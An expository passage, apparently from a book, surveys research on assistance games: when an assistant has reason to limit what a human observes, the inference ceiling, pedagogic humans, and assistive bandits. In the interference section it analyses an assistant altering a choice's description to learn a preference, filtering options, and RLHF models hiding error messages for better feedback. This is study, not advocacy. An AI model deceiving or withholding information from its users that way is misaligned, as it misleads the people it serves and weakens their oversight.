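In the game that Garber and colleagues studied, the machine could not control what the human saw, but many real assistants can. Emmons and colleagues mention chatbots that search the web and return only a summary. They analyse a game in which the machine's actions can change the human's observations, and find that even a machine with exactly the human's goals sometimes has a reason to show her less than it could.

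### The game, and what counts as interference

The partially observable assistance game adds private observations to the full assistance game. It runs over many steps, and the human still learns θ at the start. After each step, each player receives an observation whose probabilities depend on the new state and on what both players just did. Either player can therefore act to inform the other or to leave the other less informed. The one-decision game with private observations is a special case.

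Under the paper's definition, a machine interferes when it gives the human a less informative signal even though another action would have given a more informative one with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other, possibly by adding randomness, but couldn't do the reverse. Suppose the bakery robot can show either the oven's temperature or a light that comes on above 200 degrees. The baker can work out from the temperature whether the light would be on, but she can't work out the temperature from the light. Showing only the light is therefore interference if the two displays are otherwise equivalent, but not if showing the temperature slows the oven down. The definition ignores what the baker already knows, so covering a gauge she has just read can also count as interference.

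Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". They show that a human who knows the machine's policy can form calibrated beliefs, meaning things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Interference leaves her less certain but doesn't mislead her. A human who doesn't know the policy can be misled, and one of the examples below would look to her like a plain lie.

### A machine with nothing of its own to tell

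In the first example, a machine installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics processors, on a remote computer. The installation works half the time, and the computer reports the result only if the machine turns logging on. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a report, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it, and the pair earns 0. With a report, she runs it only when the installation worked, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The machine therefore turns logging on, even though this lets her see its failures. Earlier work found the opposite incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training language models on people's judgements of their output. A model trained this way can get better feedback by hiding error messages.

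Theorem 4.2 generalises the example. If the machine has no private information, meaning that the human can work out everything it has observed from her own observations, then some optimal policy pair contains no interfering actions. The proof starts from an optimal pair in which the machine interferes. Each interfering action is replaced with its more informative equivalent, and the human blurs the extra information herself and then acts as before, so the payoff stays the same. She knows when to blur because she can work out what the machine has observed.

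### Filtering a list to pass on what the machine knows

The proof fails once the machine has information the human lacks. In the next example, the human wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA. Only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. She can see which versions are available, and the machine has the information about which are compatible. Before she looks, the machine can remove any versions from her list. This gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, and all of them interfere except removing nothing. Installing a version that is available and compatible is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0.

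Suppose four versions are available and only one is compatible. The human picks the compatible one a quarter of the time when she sees the full list. If the machine removes the incompatible versions, she picks it every time. Every optimal policy pair in this game includes interfering actions.

The human doesn't need to know that the machine has filtered the list. Emmons and colleagues say that a human "observes naively" if she interprets her observations as if nobody had interfered with them, and a naive observer does perfectly well here by installing anything she sees. Naive people are sometimes harder to inform. The warehouse operator in Tong's game, who ignores what the robot's question implies, would step in only if she already put the chance of a hazard above about 0.34. Filtering works on such a person because it changes her options, so she doesn't have to infer anything.

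The machine no longer needs to interfere if it can send her a message describing everything it has observed (Theorem 4.5). It could then leave the list alone and tell her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues don't think this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may not understand them.

They also offer a second definition, which looks at the machine's whole policy instead of at single actions. If the human knows that the machine removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the filtered list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Neither list is simply a blurred copy of the other, so this policy doesn't interfere in the second sense. By the same standard, a machine that knows a door is locked may interfere by not trying the handle in front of her, since she would learn something from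 the attempt and it would change nothing. Theorem 4.7, another two-player counterpart of Good's theorem, states that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair without interference at the level of policies.

Theorem 4.7 doesn't guarantee much to a person who has never heard of the policy. She makes the right choice from the filtered list, but she comes to believe that the missing versions are unavailable. If she were about to replace the other software, she might have needed one of them. The example excludes this possibility by giving her no knowledge of her own except which versions are available.

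### Altering a choice to learn a preference

The second incentive arises when the human has the private information. She is choosing between two nodes (computers) on a cluster. A node may be built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs may come from Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD. The assistant doesn't know either preference, and it will later have to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her. Getting that choice right is worth 10, while her choice now is worth at most 1.

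Suppose that both nodes on offer now are CPU nodes, one from each maker. If she simply takes the one she likes, the machine learns which maker she prefers, which is no help with the later job. But the machine can alter the description so that one of the nodes appears to have GPUs. Her choice then reveals what it needs to know. If all her possible preferences are equally likely, the average payoffs are:

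| What happens | Her choice now | The later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True description, she takes her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Altered description, she takes her apparent favourite | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True description, she uses her choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True description, she tells the machine what she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the third row, the two agree beforehand that she takes the first node if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, whoever made them. This row shows why the example doesn't contradict Theorem 4.2. The machine has no private information here, and an optimal policy pair without interference exists, but that pair requires her to ignore what she likes about the nodes in front of her.

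The fourth row is the remedy in Theorem 5.3. If both players can send messages, and each has enough different messages to report everything it privately knows, some optimal policy pair has no interference in either sense and requires nothing unnatural of the human. A channel from the machine to the human is not enough, because the human has the missing information. In the cluster example, she can easily say "GPU". A baker who can't say what she is looking for in a crust doesn't meet the theorem's condition, so the machine still has a reason to arrange her choices. It could do so honestly by baking one light loaf and one dark one and watching which she takes, but the cluster example has no equivalent.

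### Why a skilled person might act naively

Emmons and colleagues rule out the code in the third row by assuming that the human acts naively. A human acts naively if she takes an action with the highest immediate reward whenever her choice has no effect on the next state of the world. In those cases, she will not pick a worse option just to send a message. They argue that people are unlikely to use consequential actions to communicate, but they offer no data.

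The literature on skill gives some support for assuming that people act naively. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) describes how a learner begins by applying explicit rules and, with enough experience, comes to see at once what a situation calls for. When an expert driver senses that he is taking a bend too fast, he lifts his foot off the accelerator without comparing alternatives, and often he can't explain why afterwards. Someone absorbed in her work in this way takes the better node, or reaches for the tray that is ready. To follow the optimal code, she would have to notice which option she was drawn to, look up what each option stands for, and sometimes take the other, which is closer to how Rousse and Dreyfus describe a novice. Naive acting therefore seems to describe an absorbed practitioner better than the optimal policy does, even though the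 optimal policy earns more reward.

Rousse and Dreyfus argue mainly from examples and descriptions of experience, and they acknowledge that other researchers give conscious control a larger role in skilled action. There is also evidence that people accept a loss to inform a partner. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, point to volleyball players who exaggerate a pass so that a teammate can tell where it is going. In one of their earlier experiments, the only partner who knew the joint goal changed her movements to make it easier to read, and stopped once the other partner was less uncertain. *Joint Action*, a review of research on how people coordinate, reports that informed leaders raised their hands higher than necessary so that followers could recognise the target. Strictly speaking, none of these people acted naively, since an exaggerated movement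 takes more effort.

But in all these cases the person still does what she set out to do. Pezzulo and colleagues model signalling as a deviation from the most efficient movement that keeps the movement's goal, so the player still passes to the left, just more conspicuously. Under the code in the cluster example, she would pass to the right to show that she prefers the left. People may well choose an option naively but still signal through how they carry it out. The machine in the example sees only which node she takes, so it would miss any signal in how she takes it.

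The definition also covers only choices that leave the next state unchanged. It implies nothing about most of what a baker does with dough, because those actions change the dough.

### A summary or the full manual

The third incentive doesn't depend on private information. Suppose a user has to run a command with one of two flags, or settings. One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The machine can show her either the manual page, which gives the value of each flag, or a short summary, which identifies only the better flag. The summary is less informative, so showing it is interference.

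A rational user would pick the better flag either way and earn 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues assume instead that she is Boltzmann-rational. When the better option is worth d and the other is worth 0, she therefore picks the better one with probability exp(βd)/(exp(βd) + 1). With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4. At β = 1 she therefore earns

4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93.

With the manual, she faces a difference of 7 half the time and a difference of 1 the other half, and earns

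½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86.

The loss with the manual comes almost entirely from the low-stakes case, where she picks the worse flag 27% of the time. With the summary, she picks it less than 2% of the time because she never learns that the stakes are low.

The advantage of the summary depends on how erratic she is, and in a direction most people wouldn't guess:

| β | Average payoff with the manual | Average payoff with the summary |
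|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |

A very erratic user is better off with the manual, because she chooses almost at random and knowing that a flag is worth 7 is one of the few things that noticeably improves her odds. The summary is better when β is above about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that, in a single decision, extra information never lowers the average payoff when β is small enough. When β is large enough, information lowers the average payoff if all it reveals is how far ahead the best option is. They also show that for any β there is a game in which the machine should interfere, since multiplying all the payoffs by a number has the same effect as multiplying β by that number.

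The paper explains the example by saying that a manual page is long and easy to misread. This is true, but the calculation doesn't include length or reading. The user in it understands the manual perfectly, knows that the first flag is better by 1, and still picks the second more than a quarter of the time. The result shows that a machine could have a reason to hide low stakes from someone who is careless about them. It doesn't show that experts judge better from summaries, and hiding details could just as easily make things worse for someone whose errors come from misperceiving the situation.

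### Five products, each half known

In the filtered-list example, interference had no downside because the human had nothing to contribute about the versions the machine removed. Emmons and colleagues built a simulation in which the human does have something to contribute. She chooses one of five products, each with two attributes that are random numbers between 0 and 1. A product's utility is the sum of its attributes. The human sees only the first attribute. The machine sees only the second, and only for some of the products. Before she chooses, the machine hides a fixed number of products. She chooses among the rest by applying the Boltzmann formula to their first attributes, and she infers nothing from which products are hidden. The machine's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second attributes, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

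When the machine hides a product, it uses its own knowledge of that product but prevents the human from using hers. Whether this helps depends on how rational the human is and how much the machine sees. In 30,000 simulated trials for each setting, with the machine seeing two of the second attributes, an almost random human (β = 0.01) did best when the machine hid four products, which amounts to choosing for her. A more rational human did worse when the machine hid too many. When the machine saw no second attributes, each hidden product lowered the payoff. Hiding became more beneficial as the machine saw more of these attributes.

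For a human who makes no errors, so that she always takes the highest first attribute in view, the average payoffs follow exactly from these rules:

| Products hidden | Machine sees no second attributes | Machine sees two | Machine sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.352 | 1.383 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.333 | 1.417 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.292 | 1.417 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.208 | 1.333 |

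When the machine sees two second attributes, hiding one product raises the average second attribute of her choice from 0.500 to 0.552, because the machine removes a product it expects to be poor. It also lowers the average first attribute from 0.833 to 0.800, because she has four products to compare instead of five. Hiding another product adds only 0.031 to the second attribute and takes 0.050 from the first. Hiding products is a crude way to communicate even when the machine sees all five second attributes. It achieves only a little more than half of the improvement the two would get by pooling everything they knew, which would bring their average to about 1.48.

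The machine can strike this balance only because it knows how much the human's attribute varies. Suppose it sees two second attributes and wrongly believes that the first attributes range only from 0 to ⅓. It will then calculate that it should hide four products, and the pair will earn 1.208, which is less than if it had hidden nothing. Her choice can't reveal the mistake, because she has only one product left to choose. The risk seems greatest where her knowledge is tacit, since a person who can't describe what she notices will have trouble convincing anyone of its value. Requiring the machine to leave the final decision to her would not help, because she still makes that decision when only one product is left.

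## How much a machine can read from what a person does

People busy with a task often don't stop to describe it, so an assistant may have only their actions to learn from. Each of a baker's actions then has to both help make the bread and show the assistant which bread she is making. As in the paperclip game, these two purposes can conflict.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured this conflict in a simulation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to collect rewards alone from a random starting point. On one map with two good areas, a person acting as an expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond its location. A person who chose a path to teach the robot visited both. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the teaching path.

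### Literal and pedagogic humans

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) pair the literal and pedagogic humans of the kitchen example with robots that suit them. A literal robot assumes that the person acts only to get the task done. The pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach this literal robot her goal, and a pragmatic robot assumes she is doing so when it interprets her actions.

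In their example, a robot that knows the pavement is allowed watches a person walk to a destination to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed too. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot raises its probability that grass is forbidden to only 2/3, because the person might have taken the pavement even if grass were allowed. A pragmatic robot becomes certain that grass is forbidden, because a pedagogic human would have crossed it if it were allowed.

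### The inference ceiling

The figure of 2/3 is a case of a general limit that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the inference ceiling. Let b be the robot's starting probability for the person's true goal and b′ its starting probability for a rival goal. Suppose that k of her available actions are best for the true goal, that m are best for the rival, and that she takes one that is best for both. A literal human who never errs has no reason to prefer one of her best actions to another. The robot therefore expects this action with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the rival. By Bayes' rule, its new belief in the true goal is

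(b/k) / (b/k + b′/m) = m·b / (m·b + k·b′).

This is below 1 whenever the rival goal had any probability to begin with. The action multiplies the odds of the true goal by m/k, so if the two goals have equally many best actions, the robot learns nothing. Making the person more rational doesn't help, since the formula already assumes that she makes no mistakes. If every action that is best for her goal is also best for the rival, she can't choose a clearer one either.

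Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate the ceiling with a person and a robot who take turns placing four blocks. The person places the first block, and the robot puts the second on top of it. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, or a tall shape, which needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores 1 and each incorrect block scores -1.

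If she wants the wide shape, her only good move is to place a block beside the stack, so k = 1. If she wants the tall one, both moves are equally good, so m = 2. After she places a block beside the stack, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape is at most 2b/(1 + b). The robot adds another block beside the stack only if this belief is above one half.

| Starting belief in the wide shape | Highest belief after her move | Shape the robot completes |
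|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | Tall |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | Tall |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | Wide |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | Wide |

The dividing line is a starting belief of 1/3. Below it, a person who wants the wide shape gets the tall one whether she places her block beside the stack or on top. If she places it beside the stack, the robot puts the last one on top. If she places it on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and puts the last one beside the stack.

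The ceiling applies to a single step, and she has only one block left to place. If she had more choices like this one to make, each would double the odds of the wide shape, and a robot that started by giving that shape a probability of 0.1 would put it above 0.5 after four of them.

A robot can also do worse by expecting too much of the person. In the grid simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot expected the person to be, and it did best at an intermediate level. A robot that expected perfection could not distinguish between the many reward functions that had the same best path. A robot that expected some error could also take into account how much better one path was than another.

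### Interpreting an action as a lesson

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get past the ceiling by changing what the robot assumes about the person. Their method, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, first works out how a literal robot would respond to each of her possible moves. It then finds the best move for each goal given those responses, and uses the result to interpret what she actually does.

Suppose the starting belief in the wide shape is 0.1, and the imagined literal robot makes occasional mistakes, choosing by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. If the person places a block beside the stack, this robot puts the next one on top 78% of the time. If she places hers on top, it correctly puts the next one beside the stack 88% of the time, because it is now certain of her goal. For a person who wants the tall shape, placing a block beside the stack is therefore worth 1.56 and placing it on top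 is worth 1.76, so she should place it on top. A person who wants the wide shape should still place hers beside the stack. Because the two goals now have different best moves, a pragmatic robot that sees a block beside the stack concludes that she wants the wide shape, whatever it believed before.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal policy pair in what they call action-separable games. In these games, every goal has at least one best move for a pedagogic human, and none of those moves is also best for another goal. Using these moves must also lose no reward, so that the pair earns as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The computation is fast because its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions each player has.

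These conditions are hard to meet. The person needs at least as many distinguishable moves as there are goals, so two moves can distinguish at most two goals. The paperclip game doesn't meet them, because she has only three moves for a continuous range of preferences, and she has to choose a slightly worse move to signal that her preferences are nearly tied.

Their test used no human subjects and only compared computed belief curves for the two robots. As the assumed rationality of the human rises, the literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approaches certainty. This confirms the derivation but doesn't test whether people act this way. The formulas also require the person to be extremely consistent. At a starting belief of 0.1, the robot should complete the wide shape only if someone who wanted the tall one would place her block on top at least 89% of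 the time. The two moves differ in value by only 0.2, so this requires a β slightly above 10. At that level, a person choosing between options whose values differ by 1 would pick the worse one about once in 30,000 choices.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives a better idea of how much human error matters. In a simulated kitchen game much like that of Malik and colleagues, having the human teach and the robot expect to be taught raised the success rate from 46% to 97% when the human was less prone to error (β = 5), but only from 24% to 29% when the human was more prone to error (β = 1).

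### Building a convention from scratch

In the block game, ordinary competent behaviour gives both players a starting point for interpreting a move, but some signals have no such starting point. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who can press a red or a blue button to make a robot fetch a red or a blue object. Matching the colours seems natural, but the opposite code works just as well if both players expect it. When neither code stands out, the players have to settle on one through experience.

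*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies this problem in a game of T rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. Both then see the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The assistant never sees the preference, and it doesn't learn what its other responses would have earned. The preferences can follow any sequence that doesn't depend on how the two play.

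The paper measures their success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed policy pair in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned).

Here α is the share of the best total that the players are trying to reach. The paper gives efficient algorithms for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, under which regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks like T^(−1/4). If the players agree beforehand on a code in which sequences of her actions stand for whole policies of the assistant, regret grows only like T^(1/2), and the average shortfall shrinks like T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the average shortfall to 0.01 would take 100 million rounds without the code and 10,000 with it.

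The human works out a good policy for both players and follows her half, changing it only rarely. The assistant learns by trial and error which response to each of her actions earns the most reward. Two partners can build a convention if one keeps her signals steady long enough for the other to learn what they mean. Agreeing on even a simple code beforehand greatly reduces this trial and error.

The 63% limit arises because choosing a good convention is difficult, even for one planner who controls both players. Suppose a baker has two gestures, and a robot can respond to each by bringing one of three trays of tools, which suit jobs 1–3, jobs 4–6 and jobs 2–5. The first two trays together cover all six jobs. If the planner starts with the third tray because it suits the most jobs, either of the others adds only one more, for a total of five.

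With three trays, anyone can check every combination. With many gestures and trays, the task becomes the maximum coverage problem, in which a planner chooses a fixed number of sets to cover as many items as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best coverage is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method can do it. The paper shows that an efficient learning algorithm with a better guarantee for assistance games would also beat this limit for maximum coverage.

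The 63% is a guaranteed minimum for the hardest games, so partners may do much better in an ordinary kitchen. The guarantee requires the assistant to see the reward after every round, which is a lot of feedback when only the person can judge the work. It also doesn't cover a person whose preferences change in response to what the assistant does. The paper proves that if an adversary chooses each preference after seeing how the partners have played, in some games the partners fall short of the best policy pair by a constant amount per round, however long they practise.

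### Where skilled work fits

Someone absorbed in her work tends to act naively, so she resembles the literal human, to whom the ceiling applies. *Embodied skillful performance* describes how consciously monitoring a skilled action often leads to choking, a failure at something the person has already mastered. Trying to inform a partner may therefore make a person perform worse, an effect the models leave out. Flegal and Anderson, in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, had golfers either describe their putting in detail or do an unrelated verbal task before putting again. Describing it significantly impaired the more skilled players. But these golfers described their actions in words, and teaching by action may be less disruptive.

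People can switch to teaching when someone asks them to. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked some participants to reach a goal on a grid and others to show a partner where it was. Those showing the goal took a route that made it clear in an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task. In a second experiment, people showing which coloured tiles were safe made detours across several safe colours and sometimes looped back and forth between them.

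Skilled musicians make subtler changes. *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching* (Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz, 2022) analysed recordings of 31 pianists who played a short exercise as if for an audience and as if for students. When teaching staccato, a style with short, separated notes, they left gaps of about 134 milliseconds instead of 128. When teaching dynamics, they made a larger jump in loudness between soft and loud passages. These changes were consistent, but small compared with the differences between pianists. A machine would probably need data on how a particular pianist usually plays before it could detect that she was teaching.

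The results on conventions offer limited help to someone who isn't teaching. A worker absorbed in her task doesn't plan a policy for two players, but her habits may be steady enough for an assistant to learn the best response to them. In the block game, suppose she wants the wide shape one day in ten and always plays as a literal human. When she puts a block beside the stack, the assistant's best response is still to put the next one on top, because she wants the tall shape on most days when she makes that move. She would therefore never get the wide shape, even after years of practice.

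A robot can also set up a situation in which a person's ordinary next step reveals her goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that does this. If a cook may be making salad or stew, the robot fetches ingredients that both dishes need and leaves her to add the kale to the bowl or the pan. In simulations with 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, the planner needed 0.7 extra steps, compared with 7 to 11 for the alternatives. However, the simulated cook always followed a recipe on the robot's list, so the simulations didn't include the improvising that skilled cooks do.

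The block robot could use the same idea on its first turn by putting its block beside the human's instead of on top. The tall shape would then have one best move and the wide shape two, so the ceiling would apply to the tall shape, which the robot already considers likely. A literal human who wanted the wide shape would reveal that goal half the time instead of never.

### Whether to assume a teacher

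A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is teaching it, so it can misread someone who isn't. Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game with a shared payoff, a pragmatic robot paired with a literal human never does better than a literal robot paired with a pedagogic human. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't raise the payoff. A pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human does, because she adapts her behaviour to it.

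The block game shows how large the difference can be. These are the average payoffs when the starting belief in the wide shape is 0.1 and nobody makes mistakes:

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Literal robot | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The pragmatic robot does badly with a literal human because half the people who want the tall shape happen to place their block beside the stack, and the robot interprets this as a request for the wide one. With these payoffs, the human must be teaching more than 78% of the time for the robot to benefit from assuming that she is.

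Milli and Dragan also tested the two assumptions on the routes people took in the coloured-tile experiment. The pragmatic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one even for people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which explains only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Using a model that predicted their routes better did not make the robot's guesses more accurate. Such a model can predict actions well but still be poor at distinguishing the goals behind them.

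Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to what a person does, and so gives her more control over the outcome, regardless of how accurate its model of her is. This is true in the block game. With a pragmatic robot, she can get either shape by choosing the right move, whereas a literal robot that initially gives the wide shape a probability below 1/3 will build the tall one whatever she does.

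But Milli and Dragan are concerned with how well the pair does on average, and a person gains nothing from control she doesn't use. Someone absorbed in her work may well do better with the literal robot most of the time. The extra control matters when she notices that the robot is about to build the wrong thing and stops to correct it. With the literal robot, she could see the mistake coming and be unable to prevent it.

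## A human who does not know the reward and learns it by acting

In every game so far, the human has known what she wanted, and the problem was getting that knowledge to the machine. But people often find out what they like only by trying it. Someone rearranging her desk may try several layouts before settling on one, and a robot that treats each layout as her final preference will learn the wrong reward. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) use this example in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* and ask how a robot could help a person who is still learning her own reward.

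### Bandits and regret

Their model extends the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. A player faces several options, called arms. Each arm pays a random amount with its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. In each round she picks one arm and sees what it pays. She has to balance trying arms to learn about them (exploring) against picking the arm that has paid best so far (exploiting).

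Regret measures what she loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. If μ* is the average payoff of the best arm and μₖ that of arm k, then

regret = Σₖ (μ* − μₖ) × (number of rounds spent on arm k).

A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Total regret still grows, because a player who starts out ignorant must occasionally check the other arms. Even the best strategies have total regret that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

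In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, and the robot then pulls that arm or a different one. She sees which arm it pulled and receives the payoff, but the robot sees only her suggestions. The arms' average payoffs serve as the reward parameter θ, and neither player knows them at the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* assumes instead that the human sees her preference in every round and that the assistant sees the reward.

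### A robot that follows the majority

Suppose first that the human knows the best arm but sometimes suggests another by mistake. The robot can then pull whichever arm she has suggested most often. Her mistakes are independent of one another, so they average out, and Chan and colleagues prove that the total regret stays finite however long the game lasts. If she suggests the better of two arms 70% of the time, then by their formula the robot makes at most about 12 wrong pulls on average over the whole game.

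The same robot can fail someone who is still learning. The proof uses one arm of known value and one of unknown value. Say a baker knows that a batch made with her usual flour is worth 0.5 to her. A rye batch is worth 1 if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't. She would like 70% of rye batches, but she doesn't know that. She tries rye first, then always suggests the flour with the better average so far.

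If the first rye batch disappoints her, which happens 30% of the time, her average for rye is 0 and she suggests the usual flour. She has now suggested each flour once. If the robot breaks ties in favour of her latest suggestion, it uses the usual flour, she learns nothing more about rye, and they never go back to it. They lose 0.2 per batch on average from then on.

The problem would arise even without the robot, since this baker, working alone, would give up on rye for good about 43% of the time. The robot is slightly more persistent than she is, because it keeps using rye as long as her past suggestions favour it. But it treats each suggestion as independent evidence, when a hundred suggestions of the usual flour may all result from one bad batch of rye.

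A robot that explores on her behalf avoids this. It could use rye on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, whatever she suggests. That uses only ten of the first thousand rounds, and the share keeps falling. Her average for rye will approach 0.7, she will start suggesting it, and eventually those suggestions will outnumber the others. Chan and colleagues prove that a pair with this kind of robot is consistent whenever the human suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other arm. The guarantee applies to the very long run, and on such a sparse schedule the baker might wait thousands of batches before she gets rye regularly.

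### A poor learner who is easy to help

A person who learns better on her own does not necessarily do better with a robot. "Win-stay, lose-shift" is a crude strategy for arms that give a reward of either 1 or 0. The person repeats the last arm if it gave 1 and otherwise switches to another at random. If one arm gives the reward 80% of the time and the other 40%, she will spend a quarter of her rounds on the worse arm, however long she plays.

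She and the robot together can do as well as the best possible bandit player. The robot knows which arm it last pulled. If she suggests that arm again, the reward was 1, and if she suggests another, it was 0. The robot can therefore reconstruct every reward and run whatever strategy it likes, using her suggestions only as evidence about the last round. She doesn't have to teach the robot deliberately, because her habit of repeating a rewarded arm and switching from an unrewarded one already gives it this information. A more sensible learner, who considers many rounds before switching, often suggests the same arm whether or not it was just rewarded, so the robot can't tell which happened.

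Chan and colleagues also derive a limit that applies to every robot, from a result in information theory called Fano's inequality. Suppose that any of N arms is equally likely to be the best and that the robot pulls a wrong one with probability at most f. Her suggestions must then contain at least

(1 − f) × log₂N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.8 bits. The formula is loose, because the final 1 stands in for a smaller and messier term. With the exact term the requirement is about 1.4 bits, out of the 2 bits it takes to name one of four arms.

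Her suggestions can't reveal more about the best arm than she has learned from experience, so the robot also has to make sure she tries the arms often enough. If she learns a lot but her suggestions hardly reflect it, no robot can help her much.

### What the simulations found

To test this, Chan and colleagues simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds, in which each arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained a neural network to play the robot with each of several simulated humans, then averaged the results over 100,000 games.

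Besides win-stay, lose-shift, the humans included an "ε-greedy" learner, who picks the best arm so far 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise. Another used Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. A third followed the "upper credible limit" rule, which psychologists have used to model people playing bandits, and a fourth used the Gittins index, which is close to optimal here. The table shows how total payoff changes when a robot joins each human, depending on which human the robot was trained to help.

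| How the human learns | Robot trained on the same learner | Robot trained on the ε-greedy learner | Robot trained on someone who knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

With the right robot, win-stay, lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player, who used the Gittins index. The gains in the table imply that win-stay, lose-shift alone had a regret of about 7.2, so assistance roughly halved it. The robot slightly hurt the Gittins player, though it could have matched her unassisted regret by pulling whatever she suggested. Imperfect training explains both this harm and the small gap between 3.5 and 3.2.

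The last column gives the results for a robot that assumes the human already knows what she wants. In every case but one, it left her worse off than having no robot at all. Chan and colleagues also had a program estimate the arms' payoffs from five of her choices under the same assumption. For three of the five learners, its estimates were worse than the even guess it had started from.

The information bound was a useful guide to which learners benefit from assistance. Across twelve learning strategies, the more a human's first five suggestions revealed about the best arm, the lower the regret with assistance, with a correlation of −0.82. Learners who acted less randomly were generally easier to help.

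### Explore, observe, exploit

In one variant of the game, the robot moves first in each round and either pulls an arm itself or lets the human choose. It sees which arm she would choose only when it lets her choose, so this variant is the closest to the off-switch game.

The trained robot first pulled the arms about equally often, which gave the human experience of all of them. It then let her choose and observed her choices. For the remaining rounds, it pulled the arm she seemed to favour. A robot trained with a human who already knew the best arm skipped the exploration and began by observing.

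When the human has to learn the reward by acting, the best time for the machine to defer to her changes. In the off-switch game, deferring is most valuable at the start and becomes less valuable as the machine learns. Here it has little value at the start, because she has nothing to tell the machine yet. It becomes valuable once she has tried things, then less so as the machine learns what she knows, as in the standard game.

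The watching stage also matters in other settings. Komiyama and Noda (2021), in *Deviation-Based Learning*, study a recommender that learns what users know by seeing whether they follow its advice. If it always recommends something, users start following blindly before it has finished learning, and it then learns nothing from their choices. It learns much faster if it makes no recommendation when it expects several options to be about equally good, which is also when withholding advice risks the least.

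### The price of not seeing the reward

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) quantifies how much harder it is for a recommender system to learn what a user likes when she is still learning it herself. The user in its model rejects an item only when her experience shows that another is clearly better. The system sees whether she accepts an item, but not how much she enjoyed it. To find the best item with a probability of error δ, it needs a number of recommendations proportional to 1/δ, compared with log(1/δ) if it could see her rewards. Cutting the error from 10% to 0.1% therefore takes about a hundred times as many recommendations instead of three times as many.

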